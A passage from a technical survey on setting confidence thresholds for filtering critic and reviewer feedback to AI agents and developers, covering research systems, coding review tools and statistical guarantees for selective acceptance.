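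Despite these doubts, the filter compares well with using a bigger critic. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter one, while keeping the filter, added 2.2 points on Game of 24, 2.2 on ALFWorld and 2.8 on WebShop. The filter itself added 1.8, 5.3 and 4.0 points respectively, and it only requires averaging probabilities that the critic has already computed.

The evidence that the system works with other models is weaker. With GPT-4o on 200 WebShop tasks, GA-Rollback completed 32.0% compared with 31.0% for the actor alone, a difference of two tasks, while the average reward fell from 51.0 to 47.4. This experiment didn't isolate the filter, so the filter may not be the cause of the weak result. Li and colleagues list the fixed threshold as a limitation, since a developer has to find the right value by experiment, and suggest adjusting the threshold during a task.

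### Making the critic wait

On ALFWorld, GA-Rollback withholds feedback based on the number of actions taken, not on confidence. The critic examines the run only after the actor has taken six actions. If a rollback leaves fewer than six in the record, the critic resumes only when the record is back to six. Household tasks involve a lot of searching through drawers and cupboards, so a critic that sees only the first few actions can easily mistake exploration for error.

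Removing the waiting period lowered success from 88.1% to 80.6%, a loss of ten tasks, while removing the filter lost seven. Without the wait, the actor completed only three more tasks with the critic and filter than it did alone. Li and colleagues also tested different wait lengths with two models. Success rose until the wait reached about six actions, where it was 4 to 8 points higher than with no wait, and then fell. The team tuned the wait on the same benchmark where they report its benefit, so these figures have the same weakness as the threshold.

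The waiting period probably helps because early complaints are wrong more often, and the token probabilities don't reflect this. Vasudev and colleagues also advise against intervening in the early steps of a run. This advice can conflict with Lin and colleagues' point that help is most valuable before an irreversible action, depending on the environment. In ALFWorld, the system can reset everything and replay it, so a late correction does little harm. But if an agent might send an email as its second action, a critic that starts after the sixth would be too late to prevent a mistake.

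### A threshold that hardly matters

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold to decide when an actor should make a new plan. Most agents choose one action at a time and call the model again after each result, which uses a lot of compute. In this system, the model plans up to five actions in one call and predicts the result of each. For example, if it plans to put a cup in the oven, it predicts that the cup will end up there.

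After each action, a small text model turns the expectation and the actual result into vectors and computes their cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. If the similarity is above 0.6, the actor continues with the plan. Otherwise the system discards the remaining actions and the model plans again from the latest result. If the oven door turns out to be closed, the actor can open it. Without the check, an actor in one of the team's examples carried on and switched on the empty oven. (For environments that return images, a vision-language model makes the comparison instead.)

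The threshold works in the opposite direction from GA-Rollback's. Raising it causes more interruptions, whereas raising GA-Rollback's threshold causes fewer.

Zhu and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, running each setting four times. The success rate barely changed, but token use was slightly higher at low and high thresholds than at those in between. With a low threshold, the actor continued with plans that had already gone wrong and had to correct them later. With a high threshold, it replanned when nothing was wrong.

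There are several likely reasons why this threshold matters so little.

- The score separates the cases cleanly. On 300 pairs of expectations and results from ALFWorld, the check agreed with human labels every time. When the two groups barely overlap, every threshold in the gap between them leads to the same decisions.
- A false alarm does little damage. The actor pays for an extra model call but keeps the work it has done, so L is close to zero. A false alarm in GA-Rollback undoes correct steps.
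- The check covers only about a quarter of this actor's actions. The system skips it for searches, such as opening a drawer, because the actor can't predict what it will find.

The flat curve also makes it less worrying that the team tried the thresholds on the benchmark itself, since a lucky choice could have improved the results only a little. Averaged over three models, the actor succeeded on 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks with the check, 83.6% when it followed its plans without the check, and 88.8% when it chose one action at a time. The actor used 35% fewer tokens with the check than when choosing one action at a time.

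This kind of check is much narrower than a critic. It detects when an action didn't have the expected effect, but it passes a pointless action that goes as planned.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, compared a fixed threshold with one that changes. Their system, VLK-RL, helps users book travel through conversation. A language model infers requirements that the user hasn't stated, such as hotel check-in having to come after the flight lands. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, uses these inferences to choose what the system says next. A wrong inference poses a risk similar to that of a critic's bad feedback, because it goes straight into the information on which the policy acts.

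The team tested four ways of handling the inferences on MultiWOZ 2.1, a benchmark of conversations about travel and local services, using simulated users and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Check on the inferences | Success rate | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 21.3 |
| Stated confidence above 0.85 | 60% | 21.2 |
| Stated confidence above a moving threshold | 67% | 21.2 |
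| Cross-examination | 72% | 17.4 |

In cross-examination, the model also acts as a judge. It questions the inferences for up to five rounds, then accepts or rejects each one.

Even the crude fixed threshold on stated confidence raised success by 11 points, a much larger gain than in GA-Rollback. The difference may be because the policy, unlike GA-Rollback's actor, was trained with the filter in place and could adapt to missing information.

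The moving threshold added another 7 points, but the reason is unclear. After an initial stage of training, the system updates the threshold after each epoch (one round of training) according to the policy's F1 score on validation data:

threshold = starting value + α × max(0, F1 − target F1)

If α is positive, the threshold rises as the policy improves, so the filter gets stricter. Yet Zhao and colleagues attribute this version's higher recall to the threshold gradually relaxing, which would require a negative α. The moving threshold may also have helped simply by ending up at a better value than 0.85, which a sweep of fixed thresholds would test. Because the threshold moves only between training rounds, the result provides little evidence about adjusting it during a task, which Li and colleagues suggest doing.

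The prompt may also have affected the scores, because it contains four worked examples with confidence values of 0.95, 0.87, 0.65 and 0.35. If the model tends to copy these numbers, a threshold of 0.85 mainly separates inferences that resemble the two confident examples from those that resemble the two doubtful ones. Any threshold between 0.65 and 0.87 would then separate them in much the same way.

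F1 was also a questionable guide for moving the threshold. The moving-threshold version had a slightly higher F1 than cross-examination (0.724 versus 0.718), but its success rate was 5 points lower.

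## Bad feedback removed against useful corrections lost

A stricter confidence threshold withholds more wrong feedback but also more correct feedback, because no realistic confidence score separates the two perfectly. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how each kind of feedback affects the agent.

### A worked trade-off

Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques, 60 of which are right. Each right critique that reaches the actor adds 0.3 to the expected number of completed tasks. Each wrong one that reaches it subtracts 0.2 if the actor recovers easily, or 0.6 if it tends to abandon good work. The last two columns give the expected change in completed tasks compared with having no critic.

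| Threshold | Right critiques passed | Wrong critiques passed | Precision | Recall | Net gain, wrong costs 0.2 | Net gain, wrong costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 10.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 16 | 75% | 80% | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 3 | 89% | 40% | 6.6 | 5.4 |

If each useful correction adds 0.3 and each wrong critique subtracts 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 gives the best result, 48 × 0.3 − 16 × 0.2 = 11.2. A threshold of 0.9 is worse than no filter in this case, because it removes 36 useful corrections to stop 37 wrong critiques that did little damage. If each wrong critique subtracts 0.6 instead, the unfiltered critic does more harm than good, and 0.9 is slightly better than 0.7.

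Splitting the critiques by score shows where the gains and losses come from.

| Score | Right | Wrong | Share right | Net gain, wrong costs 0.2 | Net gain, wrong costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 12 | 24 | 33% | −1.2 | −10.8 |
| 0.7 up to 0.9 | 24 | 13 | 65% | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 and above | 24 | 3 | 89% | 6.6 | 5.4 |

If bad feedback does less harm, the rule passes feedback that is more than 40% likely to be right. If it does more harm, the cutoff is 67%. The lowest band is below both cutoffs and the highest is above both. In the middle band, 65% of feedback is right, which is well above the first cutoff but just below the second, so the best filter threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

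A developer deciding whether to raise the threshold should apply the rule only to the critiques that the change would remove. At a threshold of 0.7, those critiques are right 65% of the time, which is below 67%. The average for all passed critiques is 75%, but it includes the highest-scoring critiques, which are very reliable.

With only 37 critiques in the middle band, the 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the developer can't reliably tell whether the true rate is above or below 67%. A wrong decision about that band would lose only 0.6 of a task per 100 critiques, while passing the lowest band to the fragile actor would lose 10.8. In this example, most of the filter's benefit comes from removing clearly bad feedback, and the exact threshold matters much less.

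The 0.7 threshold is the best of the three when the loss from a wrong critique is between 0.15 and 0.55. If the loss is below 0.15, it is best not to filter. With the rough values from the earlier studies of finished work (a gain of 0.49 and a loss of 0.11), the unfiltered critic adds 25.0 tasks and the 0.7 filter adds 21.8.

### A filter made of conditions

A filter can require each piece of feedback to meet a set of conditions instead of giving it a score. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (Su and Su, 2026) uses such a filter for agents that solve maths problems. The critic is a program that finds equations in a written solution and checks them with exact fractions. If the program parses an equation correctly, its check of the arithmetic is certain to be right.

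Feedback that flags a false equation can still be bad, because a false equation isn't always a mistake. One solution in the data tries out a possible case, arrives at −3 = 1, and correctly concludes that the case has no solution. Telling the actor to reconsider the calculation would be a false alarm.

So Su and Su add a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which reads the question and the solution and labels the role of each false equation. The filter passes a message only if all of these hold:

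- the program has worked out both sides and they differ
- the model labels the equation as something the solution asserts, and not as something it quotes, supposes or has already withdrawn
- the model labels the boundary of the claim as clear
- the label matches the current text, and the words that the model cites as evidence appear there exactly once.

The message contains the quoted passage, the two unequal values and a request that the actor reconsider the calculation, but it doesn't supply an answer. When no message passes, the actor instead receives a general prompt to review the solution, so it can still revise its answer.

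Su and Su first ran the filter on 3,400 existing solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark that labels the first error in each solution. The program found 91,940 candidate expressions but could evaluate only 2,217 of them, because it doesn't handle variables, units or approximations. It refuted 122, of which the filter passed 24 and withheld 98.

| Why the filter withheld the message | Refuted calculations |
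|---|---|
| The model couldn't decide on the equation's role | 52 |
| The model gave no label that the system could match to the equation | 21 |
| The system couldn't match the model's evidence to the text | 9 |
| The model said the solution was quoting the equation | 11 |
| The model said the solution had withdrawn the equation | 5 |

Only the 16 cases in the last two rows are the kind of false alarm that the filter is meant to catch. It removed the other 82 messages because of uncertainty or failed matching, and we can't assume that those messages were bad.

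Even an explicit label could be wrong. One solution gave 168 = 2³ × 7 as a prime factorisation, but 2³ × 7 is 56. The program caught this error, the first in the solution, but the model labelled the equation a quotation, so the filter withheld the message. In an easier case, a solution added 50, 70, 140 and 240 and got 400 instead of 500, and the filter passed the correction.

The filter cut the number of solutions that triggered any message from 69 to 24. Among these, the share whose first message pointed to the labelled first error rose from 38% (26 of 69) to 46% (11 of 24). This rise is weak evidence that the filter selectively keeps good feedback, because picking 24 of the 69 solutions at random would have kept about nine such messages on average. A message about a later step may also report a real mistake, so neither percentage is a true measure of precision. The filter also removed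 four of the five messages about entirely correct solutions, all because of an uncertain or unmatched label.

The errors the program missed mattered far more than the filter. The program refuted a calculation at the first error in only 27 of the 2,221 solutions with an error, so no filter could have pointed to the first error in more than 1.2% of them. The labelling also took about 134,000 tokens, or about 5,600 for each message that passed.

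### Repairs lost and corruptions avoided

ProcessBench has no actor model to respond to feedback, so Su and Su ran a separate experiment in which the solutions could change. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 GSM8K questions, getting 124 right and 76 wrong. It then reviewed each answer in three ways, starting from the original answer each time. Changing a wrong answer to a right one counts as a repair, and the reverse counts as a corruption.

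| Type of review | Repairs (of 76) | Corruptions (of 124) | Right at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt only | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Unfiltered arithmetic feedback | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Filtered arithmetic feedback | 1 | 0 | 125 |

The filter kept three correct answers from being changed to wrong ones, but it also lost four corrections of wrong answers, so the final score was one question lower than with unfiltered feedback. The experiment measured the answers directly, so this comparison doesn't depend on an assumed benefit or harm per critique. The corrections were probably lost because filtered feedback reached only seven of the 76 wrong answers, while unfiltered feedback reached 31.

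Su and Su found no corruptions in a sample of 124 with filtered feedback, but the filter's true corruption rate may not be zero. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.9%, because a true rate of 2.9% would still produce no corruptions in a sample of that size about 2.5% of the time. The rate observed with unfiltered feedback, 2.4%, lies inside that interval.

A direct comparison is no more conclusive. Three of the 124 right answers ended up differently under the two kinds of feedback, and all three favoured the filter. If both kinds were equally likely to corrupt answers, all three cases would go the same way a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Six cases, all favouring the filter, would give p = 0.03, but at the rates in this experiment that would take about 250 right answers.

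The filter passed nine messages, and at least seven of them went to wrong answers, so at most two of the 124 right answers received any arithmetic feedback. The zero result is therefore reasonable evidence that this filter seldom disturbs a right answer, but it provides almost no information about what happens when the filter passes a bad message.

Su and Su repeated the experiment with two other actors and with MATH-500, a harder set of problems. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for unfiltered feedback and the second for filtered feedback.

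| Questions and actor | Right at first | Repairs | Corruptions | Right at the end | Upper limit on corruption with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 124 | 5, 1 | 3, 0 | 126, 125 | 2.9% |
| 100 GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 80, 79 | 4.6% |
| 100 GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 59, 59 | 6.2% |
| 100 MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 34, 33 | 10.9% |

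The same pattern appears in all four groups. In total, the filter avoided seven corruptions and lost ten repairs. Su and Su don't pool the groups, partly because the question sets may overlap, so these totals describe only these runs. But they show no sign that the filter improves accuracy. The filter is appealing for tasks where spoiling a right answer is worse than leaving a wrong one alone.

How good the actor is to begin with should also matter. If a₀ is the share of answers that are right at first, c is the corruption rate and r is the repair rate, the share that are right after review is

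a₁ = a₀(1 − c) + (1 − a₀)r

Filtering should help a strong actor more, because it has many right answers that bad feedback could spoil and few wrong ones that good feedback could fix. At the rates for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, filtering would start to raise accuracy once the actor was right about 69% of the time. An actor that was right 90% of the time would lose 1.5 points with unfiltered feedback and gain 0.1 with filtered feedback. However, these rates depend on a handful of answers. Qwen2.5-14B started at 78% and still ended with one more right answer without the filter than with it.

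### CriticGPT's search for longer or safer critiques

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off two years earlier with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that wrote critiques of code for human reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it mainly on answers into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors then rated several critiques of each answer. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

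The critic found more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search procedure. The system forces the critic to start by quoting a piece of the code, which commits it to finding something wrong there. It samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each to quote another piece. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

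reward score + length setting × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length setting of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the system picks the short critique. With a setting of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique. The higher settings found more of the real problems but also produced more spurious ones.

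This procedure chooses between whole critiques, so unlike a feedback filter, it can't drop one doubtful comment from an otherwise good list. However, the length setting works like a threshold, and developers can change it without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best, because finding out would have meant collecting human ratings and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive. In the worked example's terms, they had the columns for right and wrong critiques but not the gain and cost.

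Human editing improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented bugs, and no length setting matched that combination. The contractors could run the code and look things up, so they had information that the reward model lacked.

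The reward score was also somewhat useful as a filter. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, mostly for tasks other than coding, and asked people to look again wherever it objected. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a serious problem. Without critiques, a second reviewer marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless by as much. Starting with the critiques with the highest reward scores raised the share of real problems and lowered the share of invented ones.

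The other experiments used short pieces of code, mostly in Python, and always gave the feedback to people. McAleese and colleagues said the rate of invented bugs was still quite high.

### Thresholds in coding tools

Several coding tools now include a filter, but they differ in who receives the feedback. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the agent itself does. Its critic is a small model that reads the agent's finished work and estimates the chance that the task has succeeded, along with the chance of each of a list of problems such as too little testing. By the defaults in OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, a low estimate sends the agent back for another round. This happens if the chance of success is below 60%, or if any one problem has a probability above 75%, and the agent gets at most three rounds. The feature is off unless the user turns it on. (OpenHands has stopped maintaining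 the command-line tool that this guide covers, but OpenHands gives the same 0.6 and three rounds for its replacement, Agent Canvas.)

The score is a chance of success, so raising the threshold above 60% sends the agent more feedback. OpenHands' sample code for developers uses 70% so that the demonstration is more likely to need several rounds. The message to the agent includes the score and names any problem that scores above its own threshold. An agent could give less weight to a message with a borderline score, but OpenHands reports no test of whether agents do.

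Under the second condition, false alarms add up across kinds of mistake, as they do across the steps of a run. The critic looks for 13 kinds of mistake by the agent. If it wrongly flagged each kind in 2% of flawless runs, independently of the others, 23% of flawless runs would get an unnecessary extra round.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their critic on about 150,000 pieces of real work by OpenHands agents. They tested whether it could predict if the agent's code would survive into the version that the user's team accepted, and it reached an AUROC of 0.69. About 54% of the test cases were successes. The critic predicted success for 87% of these, and its predictions of success were right 60% of the time, so its predictions of failure were right about two thirds of the time and caught only about a third of the failures.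 At that precision, sending the agent back when the critic predicts failure helps on average only if a wrong prediction does less than twice as much harm as a right one does good.

The specific problems named in feedback may be even less useful than the overall score. In benchmark runs, agents that tested too little succeeded 14 to 21 points less often than others. In real use the difference was one point, which could easily be chance. An accurate warning about insufficient testing could therefore make little difference to whether users keep the code.

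Wang and colleagues tested the critic as a way to choose between attempts. On coding problems that the agents sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts raised success from 57.9% to 73.8%. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 gained 17.7 points over a random choice and took only 1.35 attempts on average. The second result needs some caution, because a critic trained without real-world data gained 12.9 points by the same method but did 12.3 points worse than random at picking the best of eight. Neither test measures what happens when an agent reads the critic's warning and revises its work.

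Anthropic's tools send their findings to people by default. A plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, has five agents review each pull request (a proposed change to shared code). According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, each finding gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, and by default the plugin posts only those scoring 80 or higher. If the scores were calibrated and reading a comment took no effort, a threshold of 80 would imply that a wrong comment does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Anthropic says the threshold greatly reduces false positives but does not report how many real bugs it hides.

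Anthropic also sells a more thorough review service, in which a separate step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation explains that a team can set different standards for different parts of its code, such as reporting only near-certain and severe findings in a folder of minor scripts. The team can therefore filter more strictly where a missed bug would do less harm. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's own engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure probably understates the errors, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

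A person decides what to do with those comments, and the service can't approve or block a change. But users can also run a review on their own computer with the "--fix" option, which applies the findings directly to the code. A wrong finding that would have wasted a minute of a reader's time can then break working code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation said that lower effort settings return fewer, more confident findings, while higher ones may include uncertain findings. By the cost rule, someone who uses "--fix" without checking the results should prefer the lower settings, even if they'd want the higher ones for comments they plan to read.

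OpenAI explains its choice of threshold more fully than Anthropic or OpenHands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making, in their account, if this quantity is positive:

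P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

A reviewer should comment only when the comment is expected to save the reader more time than it takes up. Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes. The comment is worth making if it is more than 33% likely to be right, since (15 + 10)/(60 + 15) = 0.33. If the bug would take only five minutes to fix later, the threshold is 1.25, which is above 100%, so the reviewer shouldn't comment even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correcting a typo in somebody's private notebook.

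The formula could also explain why a threshold that suits people may not suit an agent. People can dismiss a bad comment, but checking it takes up their limited time, which is a reason to filter strictly. An agent can check comments easily, but it also needs a strict filter because it may follow a wrong one. These two reasons won't necessarily lead to the same threshold.

OpenAI describes no numerical threshold for Codex's filter. Developers adjust it through instructions, which range from reporting only critical problems the reviewer is sure of to reporting as many findings as possible. Giving the reviewer the whole codebase and the ability to run code worked better than changing these instructions, because it both caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

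In use, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, because developers may act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. A team that calibrated its scores on developers' first reactions would have recorded those comments as false alarms.

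When OpenAI trains a model to write code, Trębacz and colleagues want the automated checks to catch as many errors as possible, even if they also flag some correct code. They warn against using the same verifier for training and for work where avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every error.

They also warn that when feedback is withheld, developers may take a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. The cost formula leaves out this risk. An empty review looks the same to the developer whether the reviewer found nothing or found a possible problem that fell short of its standard for commenting.

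## Error guarantees and a stronger check for doubtful cases

A threshold that does well on a few hundred cases may do so partly by luck, as GA-Rollback's threshold of 0.93 probably did. A developer can guard against this by requiring a statistical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that at most 5% of the feedback reaching the actor is wrong. The method comes from research on classifiers that can decline to answer.

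### From a price to a limit

The rule described earlier from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) assigns a penalty to declining to answer. For a feedback filter, declining means withholding feedback, and the penalty can be hard to set because few developers know how many false alarms would be as bad as one lost correction.

It may be easier to set a limit on the error rate among accepted cases and accept as many as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that this leads to the same kind of rule as setting a penalty for rejecting a case. The best strategy accepts cases whose risk of error is below a threshold, and may have to accept or reject at random those exactly on it. The proof assumes that the true risks are known.

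Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped that assumption. Their method needs only a score that ranks cases and a labelled sample that the classifier hasn't trained on. They tested it on a network that mislabelled about 6.5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Using about 5,000 labelled photographs, they found a score threshold that kept the error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. The network still classified 79% of new photographs and mislabelled 0.92% of those.

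A system's coverage is the share of cases it accepts, which for a feedback filter is the share of feedback it lets through.

### How many labelled cases a 5% limit needs

To apply this to a critic, a developer collects feedback from typical tasks, labels each piece right or wrong, and records its score. The developer then starts with a strict threshold and gradually lowers it, counting at each step how many pieces would pass and how many of those are wrong.

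The observed error rate isn't enough, because a small sample can look good by chance. The developer instead calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. If *e* of the *n* passed pieces are wrong, the bound *b* solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pieces from n. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. A 5% limit then needs 59 passed pieces, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Each error raises the requirement.

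| Wrong pieces among those passed | Passed pieces needed for a 5% limit | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 286 | 2.8% |

These counts cover only feedback that scores above the threshold. If a quarter of the feedback does, 59 passed pieces require about 236 labels.

Suppose a developer has labelled 500 pieces of feedback.

| Threshold | Passed | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
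|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 170 | 3 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.80 | 310 | 11 | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The developer chooses 0.85, the lowest threshold reached before the bound exceeds 5%. The observed rate at 0.80 is also below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5%.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search tries about nine thresholds on a sample of 500, so it divides the 5% risk by nine, which raises the minimum number of passed cases from 59 to 102. A search that moves down in a fixed order and stops at the first failure doesn't need to divide the risk. It can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the first threshold must be low enough for the test to have sufficient data.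 If only ten pieces of feedback score above it, the test fails even when none of them are wrong, and the search stops at once.

More labelling cannot make up for a critic that ranks its feedback poorly. In the earlier example of 100 critiques, even those scored 0.9 or higher were right only 89% of the time. If that rate is accurate and no higher threshold does better, the only way to meet a 5% error limit is to withhold all the feedback.

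### Guarantees for model judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this top-down search to language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The user chooses a target rate of agreement with people, such as 90%, and an accepted risk of missing it, which was 10% in the main experiments. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above the threshold.

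To get a confidence score, the method prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's choices, and averages the probabilities. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of that gain remained when the examples had random labels (0.113 and 0.705), so on this benchmark it came mainly from varying the prompt rather than from imitating people.

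The system is a cascade in which Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low, the case goes to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the case gets no verdict. Each model's confidence threshold is set using the labelled cases that the earlier models left undecided. Each model is allotted a third of the 10% risk, so the chance that any of them exceeds the limit is still at most 10%.

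Jung and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a set of summaries, with 500 labelled comparisons and a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the observed error rate under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
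| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing a threshold by its observed error rate missed the target about half the time, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. The cascade met the target far more often and still judged almost as many comparisons.

The cascade can cost more than using GPT-4 alone. On Chatbot Arena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per comparison when it prompted each judge five times. With one prompt per judge, it cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

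Later research has mostly worked on the confidence score and the number of options. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) puts a trained confidence estimator into the same cascade and reports meeting an 85% target more often than the methods it was compared with on all four of its datasets. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade matched the best language-model judge on seven test sets at 5.6% to 46.8% of the cost. However, one of the better cascades was 1.4 points less accurate than the best single judge, even when its threshold was chosen with hindsight.

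In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, which is closer to a critic's task of finding which of 20 steps went wrong. For one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the share of splits in which Jung and colleagues' method met its target fell from 82% with 5 answers to 50% with 20. Li, Zhou and colleagues' method first builds a shortlist guaranteed to have a high probability of containing the best answer, then picks from it or abstains. It met the target in at least 91% of splits and, with ten answers, raised coverage from 50% to 64%.

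Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to confidence no longer tracking accuracy when there are many options. That may be only part of the explanation, because a poor ranking should mainly reduce coverage. A top-down search should remain valid even with a poor ranking, since the first bad threshold it reaches still has to pass its own test.

### Asking a stronger check about the middle

A filter with a single threshold has to pass or withhold every doubtful case. If a better check is available but takes more resources, the filter can save it for those cases. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to do this for answers from a language model. A verifier that takes fewer resources gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. The system can then accept the answer, reject it, or ask a strong verifier, such as a person or a program, whose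 verdict is treated as correct.

They measure three things: the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked, and how often it uses the strong verifier. Their theorem describes the policy that minimises a weighted sum of the three, assuming that the cheap verifier is calibrated. If a strong check costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs *a*, and rejecting a right one costs *b*, the average costs at score *w* are

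- accept: a(1 − w)
- reject: bw
- ask the strong verifier: 1.

The best policy takes the option with the lowest expected loss at each score w. It rejects when w is below 1/b, accepts when w is above 1 − 1/a, and asks for a strong check in between. With a = 10 and b = 5, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. At a score of 0.6, the expected loss is 4 for accepting, 3 for rejecting, and 1 for a strong check, so the policy asks for the check. At 0.95, the expected loss for accepting is only 0.5, so the policy accepts.

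If the cost of a strong check is too high, the two thresholds cross and the middle region disappears. For example, with a = b = 1.5, asking is never the lowest-cost option. The policy then accepts above a single threshold, a/(a + b), which is the earlier cost rule with no overhead.

The policy skips the strong check only when a score is close enough to 0 or 1, so the scores must be sharp as well as calibrated to reduce the number of strong checks.

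### Thresholds that learn from audits

Real verifiers are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that keeps the three regions but adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user sets a limit α on the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked, and a limit β on the share of right answers rejected unchecked.

The accept threshold moves only when a strong check finds a wrong answer. If that answer scored above the threshold, the system would normally have accepted it, so the threshold rises. If it scored lower, the threshold falls slightly. The size of each move is

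step size × (1 − α) / q upwards, or step size × α / q downwards

where *q* was the probability of checking that answer. The moves balance when a share α of wrong answers scores above the threshold. The reject threshold works in the same way with right answers and β.

Every answer in the middle region gets a strong check, so q is 1 there. In the other two regions, the algorithm audits a small random share of answers. Without these audits, it could not detect its mistakes in those regions. For example, if the accept threshold started far too low, the algorithm would accept nearly every answer unchecked and never raise the threshold.

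Suppose α is 0.1, the step size is 0.01, and the system audits 10% of the answers it would otherwise accept. A wrong answer in the middle region lowers the accept threshold by 0.001, while one found by an audit raises it by 0.09. The audit adjustment is larger because each wrong answer found represents about ten, most of which went unchecked.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay below α and β plus an allowance that shrinks over time, however poor the weak verifier is. With a step size of 0.05, a 10% audit rate and 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, 10 after 10,000 and 3 after 100,000. A developer who sets α to 5% would need a very long stream of answers before the guaranteed limit came close to 5%.

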